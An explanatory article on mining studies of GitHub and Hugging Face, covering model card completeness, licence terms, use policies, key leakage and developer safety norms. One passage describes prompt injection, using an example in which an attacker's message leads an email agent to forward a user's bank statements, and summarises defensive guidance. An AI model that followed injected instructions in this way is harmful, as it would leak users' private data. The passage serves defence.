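# What mining studies of open-source AI code show about safety practice

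## How public repositories are used to study safety practice

A mining study collects public repositories in bulk and measures what their files and records contain. Researchers have long studied ordinary software this way, and they now study artificial intelligence by examining the pages where developers publish models and the source code of applications that run on those models. The method is appealing for questions about safety because repositories show what developers did, at least as far as they left it in public files, whereas surveys record what developers say they do and company guidelines describe what the company would like them to do.

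### Where the material comes from

Most of the material comes from two sites, GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub hosts source code. Each project there has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Anyone can create one, so projects range from a bank's engineering work to a teenager's chatbot. Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a site where people share models and datasets. A model repository typically contains the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), some configuration files and a README, the text file that visitors see first. Large laboratories such as Meta and Google upload models to Hugging Face, as do universities, start-ups and many individuals, who often publish altered versions of somebody else's model.

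AI models reach applications through a supply chain. In a typical case, Meta trains a Llama model and uploads its weights, which makes it an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters other people can download and change. The training code and data usually stay private (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Another developer downloads the model, fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and uploads the result. This upload is a derivative model, and the Llama model is its base model. Other developers make derivatives by merging the weights of two models or compressing a model until it fits on a laptop. Somebody else then writes an application that loads the derivative and puts the code on GitHub. Many applications instead send requests over the internet to a model on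 a laboratory's servers, using an API key that identifies the account to be billed.

Everyone after Meta in this chain is a downstream developer, and Meta sees little of what they do. Laboratories that keep a model on their own servers can monitor its use and cut off accounts. Chae and colleagues note that laboratories releasing open weights often have no practical way to monitor downstream development or fix problems. Public files are one of the few places where outsiders can check what downstream developers do.

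### One repository, step by step

A hypothetical repository called *mailhand* contains a graduate student's email agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions. The agent goes through a user's inbox, drafts replies and sends them, using a Llama model that the student fine-tuned on old correspondence. A research team, also hypothetical, wants to know how many agents of this kind send messages without asking the user first.

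The team first defines its population as every public GitHub repository whose code imports one of five common libraries for building agents. *mailhand* is included because it imports one of them. It would be excluded if it were in a company's private repository, as would an agent written entirely from scratch.

The team then filters the repositories, because much of what people upload is abandoned coursework or tests that nobody ran again. Researchers usually filter by popularity, using stars on GitHub and likes or downloads on Hugging Face. The team keeps repositories with at least 100 stars, including *mailhand*, which has 340. Popular projects may be better kept than the rest, which would bias the result. Real studies use different cutoffs. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and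 Practice of ML Model Documentation*, collected all 370 models with more than 5,000 monthly downloads and then drew 50 at random, 20 from the top hundred and 30 from the remainder.

Then the team has to detect the trait, using tools that differ a good deal in the effort they require. Searching for a pattern, a fixed form of words or characters, takes the least effort. Chae and colleagues searched for safety keywords based on a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. A pattern search cannot distinguish code that sends an email from a comment that mentions sending email. A parser breaks the code into its grammatical parts, so it can tell the two apart, and with some effort it can also establish whether the sending function runs only after a confirmation step. A language model can read a whole project and answer a question about it in words, but it can make mistakes. Reading by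 hand is the slowest method. Bhat and colleagues stopped at a small sample partly because they did all of their scoring by hand, using a rubric they built from the original model card proposal.

Suppose the team uses a parser, and it flags 80 of the 400 repositories that survived the filter, including *mailhand*, as sending without approval. Two researchers read 50 of the flagged projects and judge that 45 really do so. The parser's precision, the share of its hits that are right, is therefore 90 per cent, which implies 72 true cases among the 80. The researchers also read 100 of the 320 unflagged projects and find 5 more cases. Scaled up, that is 16 missed cases and a true total of about 88. Recall, the share of true cases that the parser finds, is then 72 out of 88, or 82 per cent. The recall estimate is uncertain because it changes a lot with the number of missed cases found in the sample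 of 100. It would be 92 per cent if the researchers had found two, and 71 per cent if they had found nine. Many teams check only the flagged projects, so they can estimate precision but not recall.

The last step is to count. The team can report 80 of 400, or 20 per cent, or it can correct for the detector's errors and report 22 per cent. It also needs a rule for what counts, which can matter more than the correction. Chae and colleagues were counting models with a policy on forbidden uses. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model pages nor the licence terms mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. That seems right for a study of what a downstream developer would come across, though a study of what Alibaba has written down would include the policy.

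The files may also leave out an important safety precaution. If the student runs *mailhand* only in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which no email can leave, the repository may contain no record of it.

### The norms to compare against

A count of missing approval steps means little unless someone has said those steps should exist. AI laboratories call for them, along with many other practices. Here, a lab safety norm is a practice that laboratories recommend or require for people who build on their models. Four of these norms leave traces in public files.

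**Publish a model card that states risks and limits.** A model card is the page that describes a model: its uses, training data, test results, limits and risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019, while at Google. Until then, as Bhat and colleagues recount, people compared models mainly by their score on a whole test set. The proposal asked for results broken down by group, since a good average can hide a model that fails for some of the people it will be used on, and it asked developers to write down what the model is not for. It has nine sections:

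- model details
- intended use
- factors, meaning the groups and conditions that affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

One of the two worked examples in the 2019 paper is a card for a model that detects smiles. A reader of such a card should learn who might sensibly use the model and whether it performs worse on some faces, such as those of older people.

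Hugging Face adopted model cards and offers guidance on writing them. It displays every model's README under the label "Model card" but does not check the content when someone publishes a model, so two lines of installation instructions appear under the same label as a full report. The sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act now require developers to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues explain that these rules apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. A student's fine-tuning run adds far less computation than that, so model cards are voluntary for nearly everyone who builds on existing models.

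**Passing on the licence and the terms of use.** A licence sets out what the owner of a work allows others to do with it. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, provided that anyone who redistributes the work keeps the licence text and notices. Machine-learning licences are written for models and often restrict how they can be used. Those restrictions are usually in an acceptable use policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, which might include writing malicious software.

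In this case, the norm is a contract term. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to supply a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" prominently and keep a prescribed attribution notice in a text file. If they used Llama or its outputs to train or improve another model that they release, that model's name must begin with "Llama". The acceptable use policy is part of the agreement, which a developer accepts by using the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also requires distributors to supply a copy of the agreement. The student who wrote *mailhand* must therefore include the licence text, the display line and the notice file when publishing the fine-tuned model, and begin its name with "Llama". A researcher can check for all four with a program.

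Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, go further on one point. A distributor of a Gemma model or derivative has to write Google's use restrictions into its own agreement with users, as an enforceable provision, and tell those users about them. "Model Derivatives" covers more than fine-tuned copies. It takes in a different model that somebody trained on Gemma's outputs so that it would perform similarly. In both contracts the company can end the agreement after a breach, and the developer must then delete the model. (How well the use policies would stand up in court is another matter.)

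But the terms depend on the version. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the newest family is licensed under Apache 2.0, so the duty to pass on use restrictions applies only to older Gemma models and their descendants. A researcher must establish exactly which model a derivative descends from before claiming that it breaks its terms.

It is safer to treat outside text as untrusted and to put a check before risky actions. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a language model treats as instructions. In OpenAI's example, an attacker sends a misleading message to a user whose agent has access to their email, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and forwards them. *mailhand* is exposed to this kind of attack because strangers write most of what it processes.

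The fullest current advice is in Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models. To keep data separate from instructions, Anthropic advises developers to deliver outside content only through the channel reserved for tool results, label its source, and state in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that such content must never override the user's request. It also recommends encoding the content in JSON, a strict data format, so that an attacker cannot close a quotation mark and make the rest of the message look like an instruction. Anthropic assumes that some attacks will still succeed, so it advises developers to give the model only the permissions it needs, run tools in a sandbox, and test their own agent with planted injections before release.

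Microsoft's guide to its Agent Framework is stricter about trust. It treats only the system message as trusted, and not the model's own output. It also advises developers to consider requiring approval based on whether a tool has side effects, touches sensitive data, acts in bulk or does something irreversible. The guide lists sending email as an example of an irreversible act, and that is enough for *mailhand* to fall short. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* likewise recommends adversarial testing, and human review of outputs wherever possible.

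The laboratories do not expect all of this advice to work equally well. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that systems that try to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones usually miss fully developed attacks. This supports using permissions and approval steps, which can limit the damage even when an attack succeeds in manipulating the model.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 it published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is voluntary community guidance. Prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled"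 and for enforceable controls on what systems can access and do. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first although recorded incidents are relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, thinks expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. The evidence for gating actions is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence for ranking prompt injection first, though attacks that nobody notices are never recorded as incidents.

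**Keeping keys out of code and prompts.** A secret is a password, API key, token or private key that gives access to a service. If a student pastes an OpenAI key into `config.py` and uploads the project, anyone who finds the file can run up charges on the student's account. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers never to commit a key to a repository, and to store it in an environment variable, a value that the operating system holds outside the code. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* describes a common variant, a local file named `.env` that holds the key, and adds that the developer must list this file among those the version-control system ignores so that it isn't uploaded with the rest of the project.

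Prompts are a newer source of leaked secrets. OWASP's 2026 list has an entry for hidden context, such as system prompts and tool descriptions. SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming outsiders can discover this material and storing no credentials in it. In its guidance on prompt injection, Anthropic adds that a model should not have access to secrets it does not need.

Most of this is also advice. The one exception is OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid sharing API keys. OpenAI describes committing a key to a public repository as a way of unknowingly sharing it, so a key leaked this way is arguably a breach. GitHub also helps enforce the norm against sharing keys by scanning public repositories for Claude keys and notifying Anthropic when it finds one. Anthropic then deactivates the key and emails its owner, but the string can remain in the file. A Claude key in an old GitHub project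 is therefore good evidence that a developer once made the mistake of committing it, but rather weak evidence that the key still works.

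## How complete model cards are: the study of 32,111 cards

Hugging Face encourages developers to write model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022, or 43 per cent. (The paper also gives 44.2 per cent, which does not match its own counts.) The models with cards received 90.5 per cent of all downloads. The cards were usually short, averaging 191 words, not counting tables and code.

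### Sorting the text into sections

Developers choose their own section names, which makes the sections hard to count. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in just over 100 documents. Usage information alone appeared under 97 different names.

Liang and colleagues dealt with this by writing a program that removed tables, code, links and images, then searched each section's heading and text for keywords. They used seven categories, mostly taken from Hugging Face's template. For example, the program put any section that mentioned CO2 under Environmental Impact. This included a section called "Model Trained Using AutoTrain", whose text reports the carbon emitted in training although its heading doesn't mention emissions.

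The program assigned a category to 89.5 per cent of sections, which Liang and colleagues take as evidence that the sorting is reliable. This is rather weak evidence, because somebody would have to read a sample to learn how many of the categories were right. A keyword match also can't show whether the text under a heading is informative. The rates below are best read as the share of cards in which the program found something that looked like the section in question.

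| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages leave out models that had no card. With those included, only about 7 per cent of the models on the site had a Limitations section.

Most developers wrote about how they trained the model, and a good deal of that was technical settings such as the batch size. The Environmental Impact row is odder than it looks. Of the 639 sections in it, 542 matched the text that two automated training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, insert into a card. People therefore wrote at most 97 of these sections, in a collection of more than 32,000 cards. (An automatic carbon figure may well be worth more to a reader than a vague paragraph written by hand.)

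Liang and colleagues also split the sections into sentences and grouped the sentences by topic. Only 27 per cent of the Evaluation sections contained sentences about results. This figure is probably low partly because the analysis left out tables, where developers often put scores. Developers who did report results tended to give one score for the whole test set rather than the results by group specified in the original model card proposal.

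In a regression that controlled for the type of model, the share of cards with a Limitations section fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a Training section rose by 0.2. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so many of the newer cards must have come from new developers. The regression did not control for who the developers were, so established developers may have discussed limitations as often as before.

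### Present, filled and useful

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read model cards by hand and found many headings with nothing beneath them. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, they collected every card on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022, three months before Liang and colleagues did. Of 55,280 models, 21,902 (40 per cent) had non-empty cards. Two of the researchers sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen cards. An Intended Use section appeared in 52 per cent of these cards but was empty in 31 per cent of all 378, so only about one in five had any text on intended use. Training Data sections showed the same pattern. Only one of the 378 cards had an Ethical Considerations section, which was part of the original proposal.

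A section is present if the card has a heading for it, and filled if there is relevant text under the heading. It is useful if the text would help a downstream developer decide whether or how to use the model. Suppose the student who built *mailhand*, the hypothetical email agent, uploads its fine-tuned Llama model with a short card. Scored by hand against the seven sections that Liang and colleagues looked for, it might come out like this:

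| Section | What the student wrote | Present | Filled | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to Start | Working code that loads the model and drafts a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses | "Drafts replies to work email in English. Read every draft before sending it." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | "Three passes over 4,000 old emails, batch size 8." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limitations | "Like all language models, this one can make mistakes." | Yes | Yes | No |
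| Evaluation | "More information needed." | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental Impact | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Citation | Nothing | No | No | No |

The card scores 71 per cent for sections present, 57 per cent for sections filled in and 29 per cent for useful sections. The Training section isn't useful because it leaves out whose emails the model was trained on, so a law firm can't tell whether they included any legal letters. The Limitations line isn't useful either, because it is true of every language model. A program that searches for keywords would probably also give the student credit for the Evaluation section, because the heading contains the keyword.

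Real cards vary just as much. Bhat and colleagues describe one for a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is an older kind of language model) that does not specify whether the model suits news, reviews or social media. They contrast it with Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images. According to that card, the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20 per cent hidden, and in dark lighting. The lighting warning would help a developer decide whether to use the model with a car park camera at night.

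Counting only the useful sections is difficult because people disagree about which ones are useful. Bhat and colleagues first tried to grade how well each card covered a topic, but their raters gave different grades. They switched to 22 yes/no questions, such as whether a card explains when to use the model, and no longer tried to measure whether the answers were correct or thorough. The raters still needed several rounds to reach decent agreement. Across 132 documents, including cards from companies and from GitHub, 18 of the 22 kinds of information were missing from more than half. The Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards.

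Bhat and colleagues also told their raters not to follow links, and about a third of the documents pointed to an academic paper without summarising it. Some of the missing information is therefore in those papers, though a developer who isn't a researcher may struggle to extract it.

### Tags and hand counts

Hugging Face also lets developers tag a model with its datasets and licence. These tags are easy to count across the whole site, but developers often omit them. For *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) downloaded the records of 159,132 models in February 2023. Of these models, 14 per cent had a dataset tag and 32 per cent had a licence tag.

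They then read 389 cards by hand, choosing the most-downloaded models for each type of task. Of these cards, 58 per cent named their training data somewhere, but only 63 per cent of those that did also carried the tag. The 14 per cent figure therefore underestimates how many developers say anything about their data. Nobody can correct it exactly, because the tag may miss a different share of such cards among obscure models.

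Of the same 389 cards, 72 (18 per cent) describe possible bias. These cards belong to popular models, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 14 and 32 per cent, and the rate for all models on the site is probably lower. The sample included 62 models that learned by trial and error in simulated environments, and none of their cards mention bias.

In 2022, Bhat and colleagues found a discussion of ethics or bias in only one of their 50 Hugging Face cards. Their sample was small. Hugging Face staff were also writing cards for popular models around this time, so a few employees may account for part of the increase.

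### Scoring schemes and newer counts

Researchers have since tried to turn completeness into a single score. Jones, Jiang and colleagues, in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, graded documentation from 0 to 5. Mamirov and colleagues went much further and divided 100 points among eight areas:

| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risk | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
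| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

For each item within these areas, a program searches the web for evidence. Three language models then classify the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60.

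The scoring weights suit large general-purpose models. For instance, five points depend on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, so the student could write an excellent card for an email model and still lose them. The search also covers technical reports and blog posts, so a company with a thin model card can still score high. Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking the language models' votes against human readers, which matters because human readers found this kind of judgement hard.

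In a separate count published in December 2025, they graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 topics, using the same three levels. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it requires. About 65 per cent addressed safety evaluation and about 60 per cent addressed bias, though often superficially. Only about 20 per cent discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs.

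The share of cards covering evaluation was 15 per cent in 2022 and more than 90 per cent in the sample Mamirov and colleagues studied, but the two figures aren't comparable. They say that their cards span diverse model types and sizes but don't say how they picked them, and even in 2022 well-known models had much fuller cards than average. An undated personal analysis, *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, reports that the share of cards with a risk, bias or safety section rose from 10 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent over three years. If that is roughly right, there has been some progress, but most cards still lack such a section.

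In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten of the better cards against 43 ethical requirements, which they drew from guidelines and documentation frameworks. Earlier researchers had praised five of these cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten explained the quality of their data, training or results. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones included a risk assessment. Ten cards are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a model could be popular in 2025 without a card that covers risk.

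The newest figures come from a much larger study, *Learning From the Best*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026). They started with all 2.67 million models that were public on the site on 28 February 2026. They dropped models less than six months old, smaller than 300 MiB or liked by fewer than two users, which left 66,909. They measured the length of the cards and counted their links and code examples, but did not check which standard sections were filled in. They also searched 18 popular cards for text on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, and found some in 12. They acknowledge that they cannot use their measures to distinguish a long card from one that explains the model's limitations.

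### Does a better card bring more downloads?

Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards, with a median of 451 words for the top tenth of their models by downloads against 234 for the bottom 80 per cent. But a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one only about 65 per cent of the time. Card length was still the best single predictor of popularity among the features they tested. Jones and colleagues also found a strong correlation between documentation quality and popularity. The gap is much wider for dataset cards. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 86 per cent of the 100 most-downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, against 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads.

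Bhat and colleagues are the exception, finding no significant difference between cards from the top hundred models and cards from the next 270. But they had only 20 cards in one group and 30 in the other, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

A famous laboratory will get downloads whatever it writes, and it also has staff to write long cards, so a link between long cards and downloads doesn't show that good cards attract users. To test whether they do, Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the paper wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

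For comparison they randomly drew 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards alone. They divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the change, so that the biggest models would not swamp the rest, and compared the three weeks before with the three weeks after. The analysis is a difference-in-differences regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Treated}_i + \beta_2\,\text{After}_t + \beta_3\,(\text{Treated}_i \times \text{After}_t)$$

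Here *Y* is a model's adjusted downloads. The change in the comparison group is β₂, and the change among models with new cards is β₂ + β₃. The difference between them, β₃, is the estimated effect of the card. If downloads fall across the whole site one month, they fall in both groups, and the drop cancels out of the difference.

The results differed between the two batches. In the first, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent for models with new cards and by 2.4 per cent for the comparison group, so the estimated effect is about zero. In the second, downloads rose by 29 per cent for models with new cards (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. Averaged over all 42 models, the rise is about 12 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the 16 models in the second batch.

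Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison group had the same holiday. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, since a few models that happened to become popular could greatly change the average of 16.

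The experiment is still better evidence about cause than the correlations, because the researchers changed the cards themselves. The result makes it plausible that a detailed card sometimes brings in users. But the researchers do not say that they chose the 42 models at random from those that qualified, and they call for larger randomised studies. They also changed everything on the cards at once, so the result can't show whether users responded to the instructions, the section on limitations or simply the sight of a finished page. Download counts also don't show whether anyone used a model more carefully, which is the more important question for safety and one the experiment did not address.

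### Prompting authors while they work

If the prospect of downloads does little to motivate people to write model cards, a reminder while they work might do more. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool for JupyterLab, where many data scientists write and run code in notebooks. DocML opens a panel beside the notebook that lists the sections of a model card, including the ethical ones that people usually skip. Clicking on a section creates a text cell for it in the notebook, so the author can write about the training data while still working with it. The author can then publish the finished card as an ordinary README.

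In a lab study of 16 people, those who had the DocML tool took up better habits for writing and checking documentation and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. This is encouraging, but people in a lab know that researchers are interested in their documentation, and a short task with 16 people cannot show what developers do at the end of a long project.

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler measure that would reach many more people. Model hubs could automatically check each card and alert the author if it has no section on limitations or intended use. This would take little compute, but a check that looked only for headings would accept the student's "More information needed".

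## What model cards say about risk and forbidden uses

Most risk sections in Hugging Face model cards are templates that nobody filled in. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 to list the risks that developers themselves describe. Their program looked for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety. It found at least one in 64,116 cards, but 52,983 of those still had the template's request for information in place of the risks. Others only referred the reader to another card.

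| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk-related section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With substantive risk content | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Left after removing duplicates | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The last row counts distinct texts, so it understates how many cards include information about risk. A developer who copies a base model's risk section still passes its warning on to readers.

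*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a second paper led by Rao on the same data, reports that 14 per cent of cards mention risks and that 96 per cent of these copied their text from the set of 2,672. Both figures include the blank templates. Among the 9,668 cards with real content, about 72 per cent repeat another card. Copying is therefore common, but leaving the section blank is much more common.

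For the catalogue, the researchers ran the same search on the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues had collected in October 2022. They report that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17 to 14 per cent. However, their paper gives two counts of such cards for 2022, 5,546 and 4,546. The lower count is 14.2 per cent of the cards, so if it is correct, the share barely fell.

The change in content is much clearer. In 2022 at least 4,179 cards, or 13 per cent, had actual risk information. By 2024 the share had fallen to 2.1 per cent, even though the number of such cards had more than doubled, because the total number of cards grew fourteenfold. Rao and colleagues suspect that people who fine-tune existing models reuse the original risk section. That would explain the duplicates but not the blanks, since a copied section has content. The blanks probably came from more developers uploading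 models with the template already in place.

### Which risks developers name

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase. Its extractions matched those of human readers 90 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The 9,668 cards yielded 37,401 mentions of risks, about four per card, and removing repeats left 2,863 distinct risks. The researchers then sorted these risks into seven categories, along with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI systems that failed or caused harm.

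| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers mostly write about what they can see when they build and test a model. Some entries are specific, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) or "biases toward anime female characters". Others, such as "makes mistakes", would fit any model.

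Malicious use is the largest omission. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 per cent of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. The catalogue has a related entry from a text-to-video model's card, but it reads only "outputs realistic faces", so a developer would have to infer the risk of fraud.

Security is also poorly documented. Sixteen of the 26 ethics guidelines that Puhlfürß and colleagues consulted call for an explanation of measures against outside threats, but none of the ten model cards they examined had one.

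The gap between cards and incidents in the table is hard to interpret, partly because news outlets are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a classifier that handles long texts badly. The incidents also involve systems quite unlike those on Hugging Face, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray. So the comparison can't show how often a card leaves out a harm that its own model later caused. It does show that model cards contain a lot about bias and very little about people using models to hurt others.

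Between the two collections, discrimination and toxic content overtook system failures as the most common category of risk, and misinformation fell to about a third of its former share. Malicious use rose fourfold, and privacy and security rose sixfold. These increases start from small numbers, about five entries for malicious use and two or three for privacy and security, because the 2022 catalogue has only 474 distinct risks. Rao and colleagues link both increases to the growing number of models that handle images, sound or video, whose cards mention these risks more often.

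### Mentions, examples and measurements

Downstream developers need to know how serious a risk is as well as what it is. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) looked at how much detail model developers give. They started with 2,347 documents, mostly cards of popular Hugging Face models but also cards and README files from GitHub. They dropped those without ethical content, kept one from each group of near-identical texts, and read the remaining 265.

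About half of the 265 documents discussed risks in how the model behaves. Of these, 75 per cent only mentioned the risk briefly, 18.5 per cent gave an example and 6 per cent, or about eight documents, gave a measured result. One of those eight, the card for a model that detects toxic comments, has a table of its performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. Among the cards that gave an example, the one for ALBERT, an older language model, includes code that shows how the model's predictions differ for men and women. Much more often, a card states only that the output may be biased.

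Advice on handling the risks was equally thin. Of the documents that offered any, 35 per cent suggested something a developer could act on, such as screening the model's inputs and outputs. The rest gave abstract advice. The StableBeluga-13B card, for instance, tells developers to run safety tests suited to their application, which is sensible but doesn't help them decide what to test.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao's team built a tool that retrieves relevant risks from existing model cards and incident reports, arranges them by how someone might use the model, and gives a mitigation for each. They asked 50 developers to assess a model for use in hiring, and 74 per cent preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card. In a later study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media task. Those who had the report gave better reasons and chose more cautiously.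 Both studies used set tasks, so they don't show whether developers would read such a report when they are in a hurry to ship.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Popular models have fuller documentation by most measures. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most-downloaded models and found that 99.6 per cent had a model card and 85.0 per cent had an explicit licence. Safety-specific fields were present for 75.2 per cent, but only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable use policy.

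The 75.2 per cent figure should be treated with caution because the audit's keyword list is very broad. The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities scores in both categories. The word "environment" counts towards environmental impact, even though many cards use it when explaining how to set up a software environment. The audit found keywords from the weapons category in 256 cards, but it seems unlikely that half of the leading models' cards discuss weapons.

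A keyword search also can't distinguish a disclaimer from a test result. It counts a warning that the model may cause harm the same as a report of how many of a thousand harmful requests the model refused. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections rely on such disclaimers and seldom explain how the model was tested.

Gao and colleagues measured how often this kind of search goes wrong. Their narrower list of ethics keywords matched 656 of 1,869 popular Hugging Face cards. They read a sample of the matches and found that 36 per cent had nothing to do with ethics. Most of the errors came from the words "disclaimer" and "private", the latter in phrases such as "private discussion channel". Correcting for the false hits leaves about 420 cards, or 22 per cent of the total. The share of the top 500 with real safety information is therefore probably well below 75 per cent, but working out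 how far below would require reading the cards.

The audit found that the safety text in model cards varied by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers compared the wording of whole cards by computer, several developers' cards formed distinct clusters. Downloads accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01).

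This seems at odds with Wu and colleagues' finding that popular models have longer cards. But they compared models across much of the site, whereas every model in the audit was among the most popular, and downloads may matter less within that group. The differences between developers suggest that safety text depends largely on how each developer usually writes its cards. If so, one decision at Alibaba could change the cards of nearly a fifth of the top 500.

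The audit left out Alibaba's use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so counting it would have raised the share of models with a use policy from 21 to about 40 per cent. Of the 500 models, 61.4 per cent have a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0.

### What the policies forbid

Use policies cover much of what model cards leave out. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers, 12 of whom released the weights of their main model. Misinformation is explicitly banned in 26 of the policies, and so is harassment. Violating privacy, discrimination and content that harms children are each banned in 21. These policies mainly address misuse by people, which accounts for 4 per cent of the risks in model cards. Some developers may leave misuse out of the card because they think it belongs in the policy. That only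 helps readers who have a policy to read, and most of the top 500 cards don't refer to one.

The policies also differ widely. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Only seven policies named weapons. But Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical, so a developer that simply bans illegal activity may forbid more than the count implies.

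### Whether a use policy binds anyone

A model card can list out-of-scope uses, but as Klyman points out, it is not an enforceable contract. A use policy can be legally binding if the developer includes it in a licence or terms of service.

Chae and colleagues argue that a policy published beside an Apache or MIT licence may bind nobody. An open-source licence gives everyone permission under copyright law, and people can rely on that permission without agreeing to anything. But a list of forbidden uses needs the user's consent or some legal substitute for it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them.

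A developer accused of breaking the policy could also reply that the Apache licence allowed what they did. The licence grants broad rights to use and change the work, and none of its conditions for passing the work on requires avoiding certain uses.

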